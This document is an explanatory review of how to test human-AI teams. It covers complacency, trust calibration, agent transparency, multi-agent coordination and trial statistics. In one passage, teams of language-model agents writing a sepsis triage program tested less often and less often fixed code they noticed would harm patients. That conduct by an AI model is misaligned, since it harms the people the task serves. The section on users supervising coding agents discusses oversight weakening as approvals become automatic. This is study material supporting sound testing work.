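These results mostly concern supervised tools, not machines that act on their own initiative. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. The participants also had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 trials, and never told people whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

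When people received both explanations and feedback, the team tended to beat the better partner working alone (+0.30, though the estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero). With explanations but no feedback, the team did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31). None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Even so, testers should not assume that an experienced crew will show the average loss, or treat *a* and *b* as fixed traits of an operator that can be measured once and used for every machine.

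### How a correct answer gets lost in conversation

The formula also assumes that the machine's accuracy stays at 90 per cent no matter who uses it. This assumption is reasonable when the machine reads its own sensors, but a chatbot's accuracy depends on what the user tells it.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,298 people in the United Kingdom were asked to imagine themselves in medical situations, such as having a sudden severe headache. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use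 at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The gap between the models and their users was smaller for the course of action, which the models chose correctly in 56.3 per cent of cases and people using them in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

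The transcripts show that relevant conditions were lost both during the conversations and when users wrote down their answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because users had not given them the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. In their final answers, users named a relevant condition at most about half as often as the models had mentioned one. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34 per cent were relevant, compared with 39 per cent of those in users' final answers, so users were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

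The models were also inconsistent. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Exam results would not have predicted any of this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from a medical exam benchmark about the same conditions. Models that scored above 80 per cent on a topic sometimes had users who scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. The models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. A newer model might ask better questions, but testers would have to watch people use it to find out, because a higher exam score would not be enough evidence.

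Medical training does not remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI assistance did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, and another in which a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only slightly. In both studies, the AI did better alone than with the doctors. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes Joint Activity Testing, a method that shows how people perform when the machine's performance is strong, mediocre or poor. In healthcare, the testers found that AI assistance improved some outcomes and worsened others, and that experts often struggled to notice and recover from the machine's mistakes. Such a test measures both *a* and *b* because it includes enough cases in which the machine is wrong.

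### Partners who act at the same time

A person can consider a machine's advice before acting. In active teaming, both partners act at once, and each has to anticipate the other. Much of the evidence comes from two cooperative games.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, as many times as they can before time runs out. The researchers trained some agents to play with copies of themselves, which is called self-play, and others to play with a model of a human player learned from recorded games between people. They then paired each agent with a second model of a human player, built from separate recordings.

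The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. When paired with the model of a person, they struggled to match even a simple agent that only imitated human moves. The agents trained with a human model did much better. The pattern was the same but weaker in games with real people.

Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play had worked so well in competitive games such as Go. In their example of a contest, the machine picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In their shared task, it picks a move that earns both players 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but only 1 each if the partner chooses differently. A partner's mistakes, unlike an opponent's, hurt the machine, particularly if it did not expect them. A self-play score therefore measures how well the machine does with a partner that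 shares all its habits, which no human partner does.

A team can fail even when each partner carries out their own plan correctly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomato soup to the game. In one run, a person collected tomatoes to make it, but the agent ignored this and kept adding onions, so they served mixed soups that were worth nothing. A tester who watched only the agent would have seen it handle onions correctly.

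Better training can reduce such failures. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents. In one kitchen, people scored higher on average with an agent that had practised with many different styles of cooperation than with an expert human partner. The result was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that the earlier agents failed because of how they were trained, not because people and machines cannot coordinate.

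The other game is Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can communicate only through limited hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. The code works perfectly between two such agents, but no person would understand it at first. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that agents with hand-written rules by then scored slightly lower than learned agents, but people still considered the rule-based agents better teammates. An experiment by Siu and colleagues that year also suggested that people do not necessarily prefer the higher-scoring partner, but it did not settle whether a learned agent could ever be the more popular one.

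*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 241 people each played four games with one AI partner and four with another, then rated the teamwork. They gave some of the highest ratings to learned agents that base their play on the state of the game and avoid private codes.

The researchers had already tested every agent without people, first with copies of itself and then with a range of unrelated agents. The agent that did best with unrelated agents still got low ratings from people. Excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation with teamwork ratings was 0.17 for scores with copies and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for scores with unrelated agents. Scores with copies therefore accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. Some of this weakness is unavoidable because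 two people can rate the same agent differently.

The ratings measure what people thought of their partners, not how well the teams played. But even the average score with human partners had a correlation of only 0.20 with the ratings, so testers cannot use the team's results to predict whether operators will accept a machine either. One behaviour did seem to matter, which was throwing away a card that was certain to be playable given the information the agent had. An agent's rating was about 0.9 points lower on a 35-point scale for every 0.1 percentage point increase in how often it did this. Siu and colleagues needed human players to discover that these moves mattered, but testers can count them without human players.

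The best partner may also depend on the person. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents generally did better with less experienced players, while expert players clearly did best with other experts. Each group played few games, so this is only a tendency.

### The same parts in a different arrangement

Changing the rules for how the person and the machine work together can also have a large effect. Richard and colleagues note that introducing an agent changes who decides what, who exchanges information with whom, and who knows what. These changes can affect the team's performance even when the technology stays the same.

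Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, studied this in a simulated minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, and either a person or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear. One of them then chooses a road, and a ground vehicle follows it. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies more with the terrain. The people in the simulation were not real. Singh and Szajnfarber modelled them as rules in the software, and compared arrangements such as these:

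| Arrangement | How the simulated person and the AI share the work |
| --- | --- |
| Human approver | The person must approve the AI's classification and takes over when its confidence is too low |
| AI on the loop | The person classifies, and the AI overrides when it disagrees and is clearly more confident |
| Human-AI team | Each classifies the terrain on which it has the better record |
| Command by veto | The AI chooses the road, and the person may reject its choice but need not respond |
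| Executive command | The person tells the AI to be cautious or aggressive |
| AI delegates | The AI lets the person choose between roads with similar travel times |

The simulations varied map size, terrain, mine density and both partners' confidence, and recorded travel time, path length, mines hit and classification errors. The results for mixed teams sometimes fell outside the range one might expect, which is slower than the AI alone, faster than people alone, and with a risk between the two. The arrangement, the environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects. Enough extra simulation runs will make almost any difference significant, but some of the changes were large.

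A simpler version of the simulation shows how a mixed team can end up outside the limits. In Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, the AI takes one minute to analyse a stretch of road and a person takes 30. A human approver spends five minutes reviewing the AI's analysis, and if they reject it, a person redoes it. A rejected stretch therefore takes 36 minutes (1 + 5 + 30), six more than if a person had analysed it from the start. If the approver rejects more than 80 per cent of the AI's work, the team spends more time on analysis than people would alone.

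In that version, the approver rejected far less. On average, the AI alone took 75.6 minutes and hit 0.26 mines, people alone took 212 minutes and hit none, and the mixed team took 101.8 minutes and hit none. These numbers are rough, since another chart in the same presentation gives 137 minutes for people alone. In these figures, the mixed team was as safe as people alone and kept most of the AI's speed. But that balance depends on how often the approver steps in, which testers could not have learned from the two solo results.

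In the 2025 simulation, enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines and the confidence the same considerably changed how some arrangements performed relative to others. This is possibly because the simulated approver becomes less demanding after each correct decision by the AI and more demanding after a mine, and a longer route allows more of these adjustments. The cause may be different for other arrangements, but a tester who chose the best arrangement on a small map could easily choose the wrong one for a large map.

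Singh and Szajnfarber wrote the rules for the simulated people, so the simulation shows what can happen but does not predict what real crews would do. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, therefore presents it as a way to decide which arrangements are worth testing with people.

Teams made up entirely of AI agents allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can change the roles while keeping every member the same. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same language model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a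 patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each comes to an average of $1,445 a patient.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second job, writing a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, while the other four lost 12 to 17. Testers could not have predicted how a team would behave from how its model behaved alone, or predicted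 the result for one job from the result for the other.

The manager had split the work into eight parts, and the programmers tended to keep to their own. On the sepsis job, teams tested the complete program on real data less often than the single agent did, and they less often tried to fix it when they noticed that it would harm patients. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for these differences. These differences explained less of the gap on the news job.

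Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought the sepsis results back to the single agent's level and closed most of the gap on the news job, except with one model.

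The teams scored lower on safety but also had lower costs, so they had made a different compromise rather than simply done the job badly. The models all come from one company. None of the teams included a person, so Srinivasan and colleagues cannot say how people would respond to such roles. But their results show that good members can make a worse team for reasons other than human psychology.

### When the parts do predict the team

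Separate tests are still worth running because they rule out bad parts. If a machine is right in only 60 per cent of cases, a person would have to correct three-quarters of its errors, without spoiling any correct answers, for the team to reach 90 per cent. A tester can reject that machine, or a robot that does not stop on command, without recruiting any operators. A good result in a separate test is a much weaker basis for a decision, because the language models in the medical experiment were excellent alone and that did not predict how well they would work with people.

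Separate tests can also predict the team's performance when the partners judge independently and a fixed rule combines their answers. Berger and colleagues say the benefits of combining human and AI judgements statistically in this way are well documented. Suppose a person and a machine search the same images for mines, neither sees the other's answer, their errors are unrelated, and an alarm from either stops the vehicle. If the person misses 20 per cent of mines and the machine misses 10 per cent, the team misses 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent. If each gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of clear images, the team gives one on 9.75 per cent.

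If the same mines are hard for both, the team could miss up to 10 per cent. Testers should therefore give both the same images and count the shared misses. A prediction based on that count fails if the person sees the machine's answer first, or searches less carefully because the machine is searching too. Active partners usually see and respond to each other's work.

A fixed division of labour might make a team more predictable, because each partner does only the part it does best. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that divided the subtasks in advance. On average, the combination beat the better partner by 0.22, but the uncertainty was large enough that a substantial loss was also possible. When the machine only gives advice, their results suggest a rule of thumb that a gain is likely if the person is better alone and a loss is likely if the machine is. Separate tests are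 enough to apply this rule, but they cannot show how large the gain or loss will be.

The evidence for testing the whole team is strongest when a person has the final say over a machine that does better alone. The meta-analysis found the largest average loss in these cases. The evidence is also strong when the user must supply the facts, though much of it comes from the one large experiment on medical advice. When both partners act at once, the evidence comes mainly from the games Overcooked and Hanabi, whose rules are far simpler than those of real operations. Testers of a robot like the Autonomous Squad Member have to rely mostly on evidence from these games, because the robot and the soldiers move at the same time and nobody approves every step.

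## How do operators change as they work with the machine?

As operators gain experience with a machine, they change how often they correct its errors and how often they replace its correct answers with wrong ones. Someone who has watched a supply robot choose good routes for a month checks it differently than on the first day, so a test result depends partly on when testers collected it.

### How checking declines

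Suppose the robot proposes a bad route 5 per cent of the time, and a new operator checks every proposal. The operator finds that nearly every route is fine. Checking takes time and other work is waiting, so the operator starts to skip some checks, which is sensible given the evidence so far.

But an operator who skips checks also sees fewer of the robot's errors. An operator who checks every route finds five bad ones in a hundred. One who checks a tenth of them, and never hears about errors in the rest, finds about one bad route in every two hundred overall. To that operator, the robot's error rate looks ten times lower than it is, which seems to justify even less checking. Some errors become obvious anyway, such as when the robot gets stuck in a ditch, but an operator can miss minor ones for a long time.

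Operators then shift their attention to other tasks. Human factors researchers call it complacency when a busy person leaves an imperfect machine to operate without intervening. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists high workload, consistently reliable machines and inexperience among the conditions that encourage complacency, so novices can be complacent too.

An operator who has stopped watching loses situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is happening and anticipating what comes next. Over months, the operator may also get worse at planning routes by hand. Neither loss matters much while the robot is right, so a test in which every run succeeds can easily miss both.

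A late failure reveals the effects of inattention and lack of practice. Suppose the robot makes a mistake eight seconds before a collision. An alert operator takes one second to notice, two to understand the problem, one to choose a response and one to carry it out, which leaves three seconds to spare. If the operator is reading messages and takes four seconds to notice, and lack of practice adds a second each to choosing and acting, the response takes ten seconds and comes two seconds too late.

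The machine's design also affects how much time operators have to oversee it. Sparrow and colleagues warn that some machine decisions may be too fast or too remote for adequate human oversight. Agents that delegate work to other agents speed things up further, and Richard and colleagues point out that this shortens the time between a failure and its consequences.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a machine and how reliable it is. If a machine is right in 90 per cent of cases, an operator who believes it is right in 99 per cent over-trusts it and will tend to accept its errors. An operator who believes it is right in only 70 per cent under-trusts it and will tend to redo good work or replace correct answers with wrong ones.

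Operators need to know how a robot's reliability varies with conditions, as well as its average. Suppose the robot is right 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 63 per cent of the time in fog, and a quarter of its missions are in fog. Its overall reliability is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 90 per cent. An operator who expects 90 per cent in all weathers will trust the robot too little in clear weather and too much in fog.

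Operators' behaviour can also differ from their beliefs. An operator who knows the robot often makes mistakes may still accept its route because there is no time to find another. Testers therefore need to observe how operators respond to good and bad suggestions, as well as ask how much they trust the machine.

### How much reasoning should an agent show?

Wright and colleagues did both in two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory. Each had 60 participants, whose average age was about 21. They supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. A planning agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, and the participant accepted or rejected each one. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, of which 12 were right and six wrong.

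The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw the reason for it, and the third saw both, along with how many hours old the information behind the suggestion was. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route only. In the second, it also showed hazards on the alternative route, and the reasons were more detailed.

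| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 (first experiment) | Correct suggestions rejected, of 12 (first experiment) | Trust score, from 12 to 84 (first experiment) | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 (second experiment) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 | 0.90 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 | 1.50 |

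In the first experiment, participants who saw the agent's reasons caught 81 per cent of its errors, compared with 46 per cent for those who did not. Participants who saw the reasons rejected slightly more correct suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Also showing them the age of the information undid much of the gain in errors caught.

The group that used RoboLeader best trusted it least, although the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the group that saw the age of the information. A designer who chose the most trusted version would have picked one whose users accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reasons.

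Wright and colleagues think people deferred to the agent because the age of the information made the situation ambiguous. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concluded from participants' eye movements that those given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most detail were more likely overwhelmed. Both groups made the same kind of mistake, but a simpler display would help only the overwhelmed group.

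In the second experiment, the agent's reasons made little difference. Even the group that was given no reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion on average, probably because participants could compare the two routes on the map. An agent's reasons seem to matter most when the operator has no other way to check its advice.

Explanations helped people reject bad advice in the convoy study, but they can also correct under-trust. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding ship collisions in a simplified simulation. In one experiment, people who were told beforehand which features of the situation the aid considered followed it more often, and did better as a result.

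Several features of the RoboLeader experiments limit what they can show about long-term reliance. The agent was wrong a third of the time, so participants had frequent reminders to check it. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so they chose without time pressure. The researchers also excluded five people who fell asleep during their sessions. This is normal practice, but in a study of complacency it removed some of the participants who were worst at monitoring the agent.

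### Better routine work, worse recovery

A machine that does more of the work usually improves results while it functions, but leaves the operator less prepared to take over. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea with their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when the machine takes on more stages of a task or leaves the person less control over them.

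For the meta-analysis, the researchers ranked the versions of the machine in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then averaged the correlations between the two rankings, which can range from −1 to 1. More automation tended to go with better routine performance (0.51). It also tended to go with worse performance after the machine broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and with worse situation awareness (−0.29). These correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much performance changed.

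The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing machines that only analyse information with machines that also recommend or take actions. In these experiments, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, although only two of the six measured recovery. An active agent chooses its own actions, so it would fall into the second, riskier group.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, so professionals may not show the same effect. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. A computer system helped the crews carry out test procedures, with varying degrees of automation. The crews did not handle a plant failure significantly worse when the system did more, and their situation awareness improved on the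 researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck open, but the computer system kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew manage a plant failure. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. They also argue that the situation awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what those readings were at the time.

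The most serious objection is about what failed, because the lumberjack effect concerns people who lose an aid they have come to rely on. The nuclear study therefore leaves open whether the effect occurs in professionals, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge. To find out, testers would have to make the aid itself fail after expert crews had used it for some time.

Earlier studies of partly automated cars also had mixed results, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. Mental workload was at an unsuitable level in some studies and about the same as in manual driving in others.

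### People supervising software agents

The developer of a commercial agent can follow users over hundreds of sessions, which laboratory studies rarely do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

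Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. If so, fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less oversight.

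The figures fit this account but do not prove it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, arguing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Novices who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The heaviest users may have been different from the start. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the report's publication on 18 February had averaged about five a day.

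Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than catching an error. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had what they needed, or wanted to take the next step themselves. To judge calibration, testers would need the number of errors users failed to stop, which the report does not include.

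Approval rates have the same problem. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of agents' permission requests. That rate could reflect perfect judgement if 93 per cent of the requests were safe, but if only 80 per cent were safe, users approved at least 13 unsafe actions in every hundred requests.

The agent also influences how people supervise it. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are useful if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic could not confirm that they did. An operator who gets used to them may assume that all is well when the agent is silent, so testers should include cases in which the agent should ask but doesn't.

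These data come from one company's product, which is used mostly for software engineering. Programmers can often check the result by running it. Anthropic expects the shift away from step-by-step approval to be slower or different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### What changing operators do to a test

Participants in the RoboLeader experiments spent about three hours training and carrying out missions. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. A short trial therefore measures people at a stage they will leave within days. It can underestimate routine performance, because novices are still learning the controls, and overestimate recovery from failure, because they are still checking the machine's work and can still do the job by hand. These errors may not cancel out.

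Learning also distorts comparisons through order effects, in which the sequence of conditions changes the result. Suppose every crew uses an old interface on the first day and a new one on the second. If crews average 70 points on the first day, practice adds 5 on the second, and the new interface itself adds 3, the average rises to 78 and testers credit the new interface with all 8 points.

Repeated runs by one crew are not independent, both because the crew learns and because crews differ in lasting ways. A crew that communicates well, for example, tends to do so on every run. Statisticians measure this with the within-crew correlation, *ρ*, the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between crews. When *ρ* is 0, a crew's runs are no more alike than those of different crews. When it is 1, every run by a crew gives the same result, so one run per crew is enough.

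If each crew flies *m* runs, the uncertainty of the overall average (its variance) is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

If eight crews fly 12 runs each, the trial has 96 runs. If the correlation between runs by the same crew is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, and the trial provides as much information as about 15 independent runs (96 / 6.5).

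Having fewer effective runs makes the test results less precise. If the team succeeds in 80 per cent of runs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 96 independent runs, but about 20 points with 15 effective runs. The latter margin grows somewhat once testers allow for having only eight crews from which to estimate the variation. If no run failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 per cent for 96 independent runs, but at roughly 20 per cent for 15.

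Flying more runs with the same crews hardly helps. As *m* grows, the number of effective runs approaches the number of crews divided by *ρ*, which here is 8 / 0.5 = 16. Spreading the same 96 runs over more crews helps a great deal:

| Crews | Runs per crew | Effective runs if *ρ* = 0.5 | Effective runs if *ρ* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 12 | 15 | 46 |
| 16 | 6 | 27 | 64 |
| 24 | 4 | 38 | 74 |
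| 48 | 2 | 64 | 87 |
| 96 | 1 | 96 | 96 |

The value of 0.5 is only an example, and testers would have to estimate the real one from pilot runs. The penalty applies when they estimate how well crews do on average. When they instead compare two versions of a machine and every crew uses both, lasting differences between crews largely cancel out, so repeated runs add more information.

### When the machine changes too

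An agent with memory can change between runs as well. Richard and colleagues warn that test evidence can therefore go out of date without any software update.

Suppose a supply robot records which routes its operator accepts. If the operator approves every valley road for a month, the robot may stop proposing ridge roads. Its software is identical to the version that passed the trial, but testers who cleared the robot's memory before each run never saw this behaviour. A different operator's choices might have led the robot to propose mostly ridge roads, so two copies of the same approved machine can come to behave differently.

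Such changes can spoil trust calibration even when the operator stays the same. If the robot was right 90 per cent of the time during training and the operator learned to expect that, a drop to 80 per cent would leave the operator trusting it too much, and a rise to 97 per cent would leave them trusting it too little. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can assess whether reliance is appropriate only against a defined baseline of the machine's performance, so they need evidence that the machine is stable before they can judge the operator.

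When results change after a month of joint work, testers can try to find out which partner changed by saving a copy of the agent's memory. They then test experienced and new crews with both the month-old agent and a freshly reset one. If only the experienced crews miss errors, and they do so with either agent, the crews have probably changed. If both kinds of crew do worse with the month-old agent, the agent has probably changed. If the problem appears only when the experienced crew works with the agent it knows, the crew and agent have probably adapted to each other in a harmful way.

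### Remedies and their costs

Longer trials are the most direct way to observe complacency and loss of skill, but they are expensive. Eight crews that each fly 12 half-hour runs use 48 crew-hours. The same crews working with the machine for 20 hours a week over four weeks would use 640. Some people will drop out, and developers may want to update the software before the trial ends. Testers can save money by letting crews gain experience during ordinary training and measuring them only at intervals, but this gives testers less control over what the crews encounter.

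A crossover design deals with simple order effects without a longer trial. Half the crews use the old interface first and the other half use the new one first. In the earlier example, the first group scores 70 and then 78, a difference of 8 points in favour of the new interface. The other group scores 73 with the new interface and then 75 with the old one, a difference of −2. The average of the two differences is 3 points, which is the true effect.

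This works only if experience with one version does not affect how crews use the other. Suppose the new interface teaches crews a useful habit that adds 4 points to their score when they switch to the old one. The second group then scores 79 with the old interface, its difference becomes −6, and the estimated effect falls from 3 points to 1. A break between conditions may help with tiredness, but it does not make crews unlearn a habit. When carry-over is likely, testers can give each crew only one version, as Wright and colleagues did with RoboLeader, but this requires more crews.

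Testers can see how operators respond when a reliable machine fails by planting a failure, such as having the robot propose a bad route at a chosen moment. If a robot fails on its own once in 200 runs, a crew that flies 12 runs has only about a 6 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and the whole trial of eight crews and 96 runs will probably contain none. The first planted failure is likely to make a crew more watchful, so eight crews provide only eight observations of how people react to an unexpected failure. Planting failures more often would give more data, but about crews that expect trouble. With real vehicles, testers also need an independent way to stop the run before anyone gets hurt.

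Fresh crews restore surprise and increase the number of effective runs, but each needs recruiting and training. The first RoboLeader experiment needed 76 recruits to produce 60 complete sets of results, and equipment faults ruled out nine of the other 16. Experienced military operators are much harder to find than students. Fresh crews are novices with the machine, so a test programme also needs crews who have had time to become complacent.

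Repeated baselines are fixed sets of scenarios that testers run at intervals to see whether the team or the agent has changed. They take little effort when the agent can run alone in simulation, and much more when they involve people. Testers need about 435 independent runs at each of two dates to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Crews also learn the scenarios, and an agent with memory may too, so testers have to vary the details without changing the difficulty, or restore the agent's memory after each baseline.

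However baselines are scheduled, a change could still occur the day after the last one. Richard and colleagues therefore propose attaching expiry conditions to evidence and making a named person or body responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the supply robot, the evidence might expire after three months, after a change of crew, or once the robot's memory has grown beyond the size testers examined. Monitoring in service would have to show when one of these conditions was met.

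## What must be measured to judge the team and explain its failures?

A mission score can show that a team did badly or has got worse since the last baseline, but not why. If a supply robot arrives late, the cause may be a bad map, a slow operator or a warning that nobody sent. Testers therefore need to measure how the whole team performs and separately record what each partner perceived, concluded and did.

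### Measures of the whole team

The mission outcome, such as the share of deliveries that reach the soldiers on time, is the closest measure to what users care about, but it does not show who contributed what. Porter and colleagues give the example of a basketball point guard who scores few points but sets up teammates to score. A team may also get a good result because a strong partner made up for a weak one. Outcomes are also coarse, because a team that barely avoided disaster can get the same score as one that was never in difficulty.

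The timing of messages is more informative than their number. Suppose the robot finds a bridge blocked at 10:00, and the soldiers have to choose a road by 10:05. A warning at 10:01 helps them, but one at 10:06 is too late, and a message count treats the two alike. Testers therefore record when information became available, when somebody passed it on and when the recipient needed it. They also distinguish information offered unasked (pushed) from information the recipient had to ask for (pulled). Logs miss gestures and conversations away from the radio, and a high message count may reflect useless chatter. Porter and colleagues point out that telling a partner something they already know is wasteful, and that the right amount of communication changes as teammates gain experience with each other.

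For each handover of control, testers need to record at least when the machine asked for help, when the person took over, and when the person first did something useful. An operator who grabs the joystick after two seconds may need another six to understand the situation. Testers should also establish who each partner thought was in control, because each may have believed the other was. If handovers come at regular intervals during the test, operators will expect them and respond faster than they would in real use.

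To measure recovery from disruption, testers cause a problem, such as a lost radio link or a new destination, and record whether the team overcomes it and how long that takes. Two teams might each complete eight of ten deliveries, but one might recover from a lost link in two minutes and the other in twenty. The comparison is fair only if both teams face equally hard disruptions at equally awkward moments.

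### What operators know, feel and rely on

Testers usually measure workload by asking operators about it. The NASA Task Load Index, the best-known questionnaire, has operators rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The ratings depend on the operators' memory and on what they expected the task to be like.

Workload measurements can also hide the benefit of a machine. Porter and colleagues describe an operator who monitors an autonomous system whenever there is time, so workload on an ordinary day is no lower than before. When the operator gets busy, they stop monitoring and the machine continues its part of the job. The benefit then appears in the team's results under pressure, which testers will see only if they run demanding missions both with and without the machine. Very low workload is also a problem,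 because bored operators stop paying attention.

The standard way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Testers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions, such as where the robot is, why it has stopped and where it will be in two minutes. They then compare the answers with the simulator's own data. This gives an objective score, but critics object that the technique interrupts the task and tests memory as well as awareness. Operators may also start to watch for whatever the questions cover. Testers cannot use the technique with a real vehicle in traffic, because they cannot pause the drive.

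Testers can instead ask questions while the task continues and the displays remain visible, recording how quickly the operator answers as well as whether the answer is right. A slow answer may mean poor awareness, or just that the operator was busy. An analysis of 243 studies found that freeze probes had a sensitivity of 94 per cent, meaning that they usually detected the differences in awareness that researchers were looking for. The main technique that leaves the task running had a sensitivity of 64 per cent, and it disrupted operators' work in 40 per cent of the studies. The analysis found no serious problem with memory or interruption in freeze probes. However, the inventor of the freeze technique conducted it, so it is unlikely to settle the dispute.

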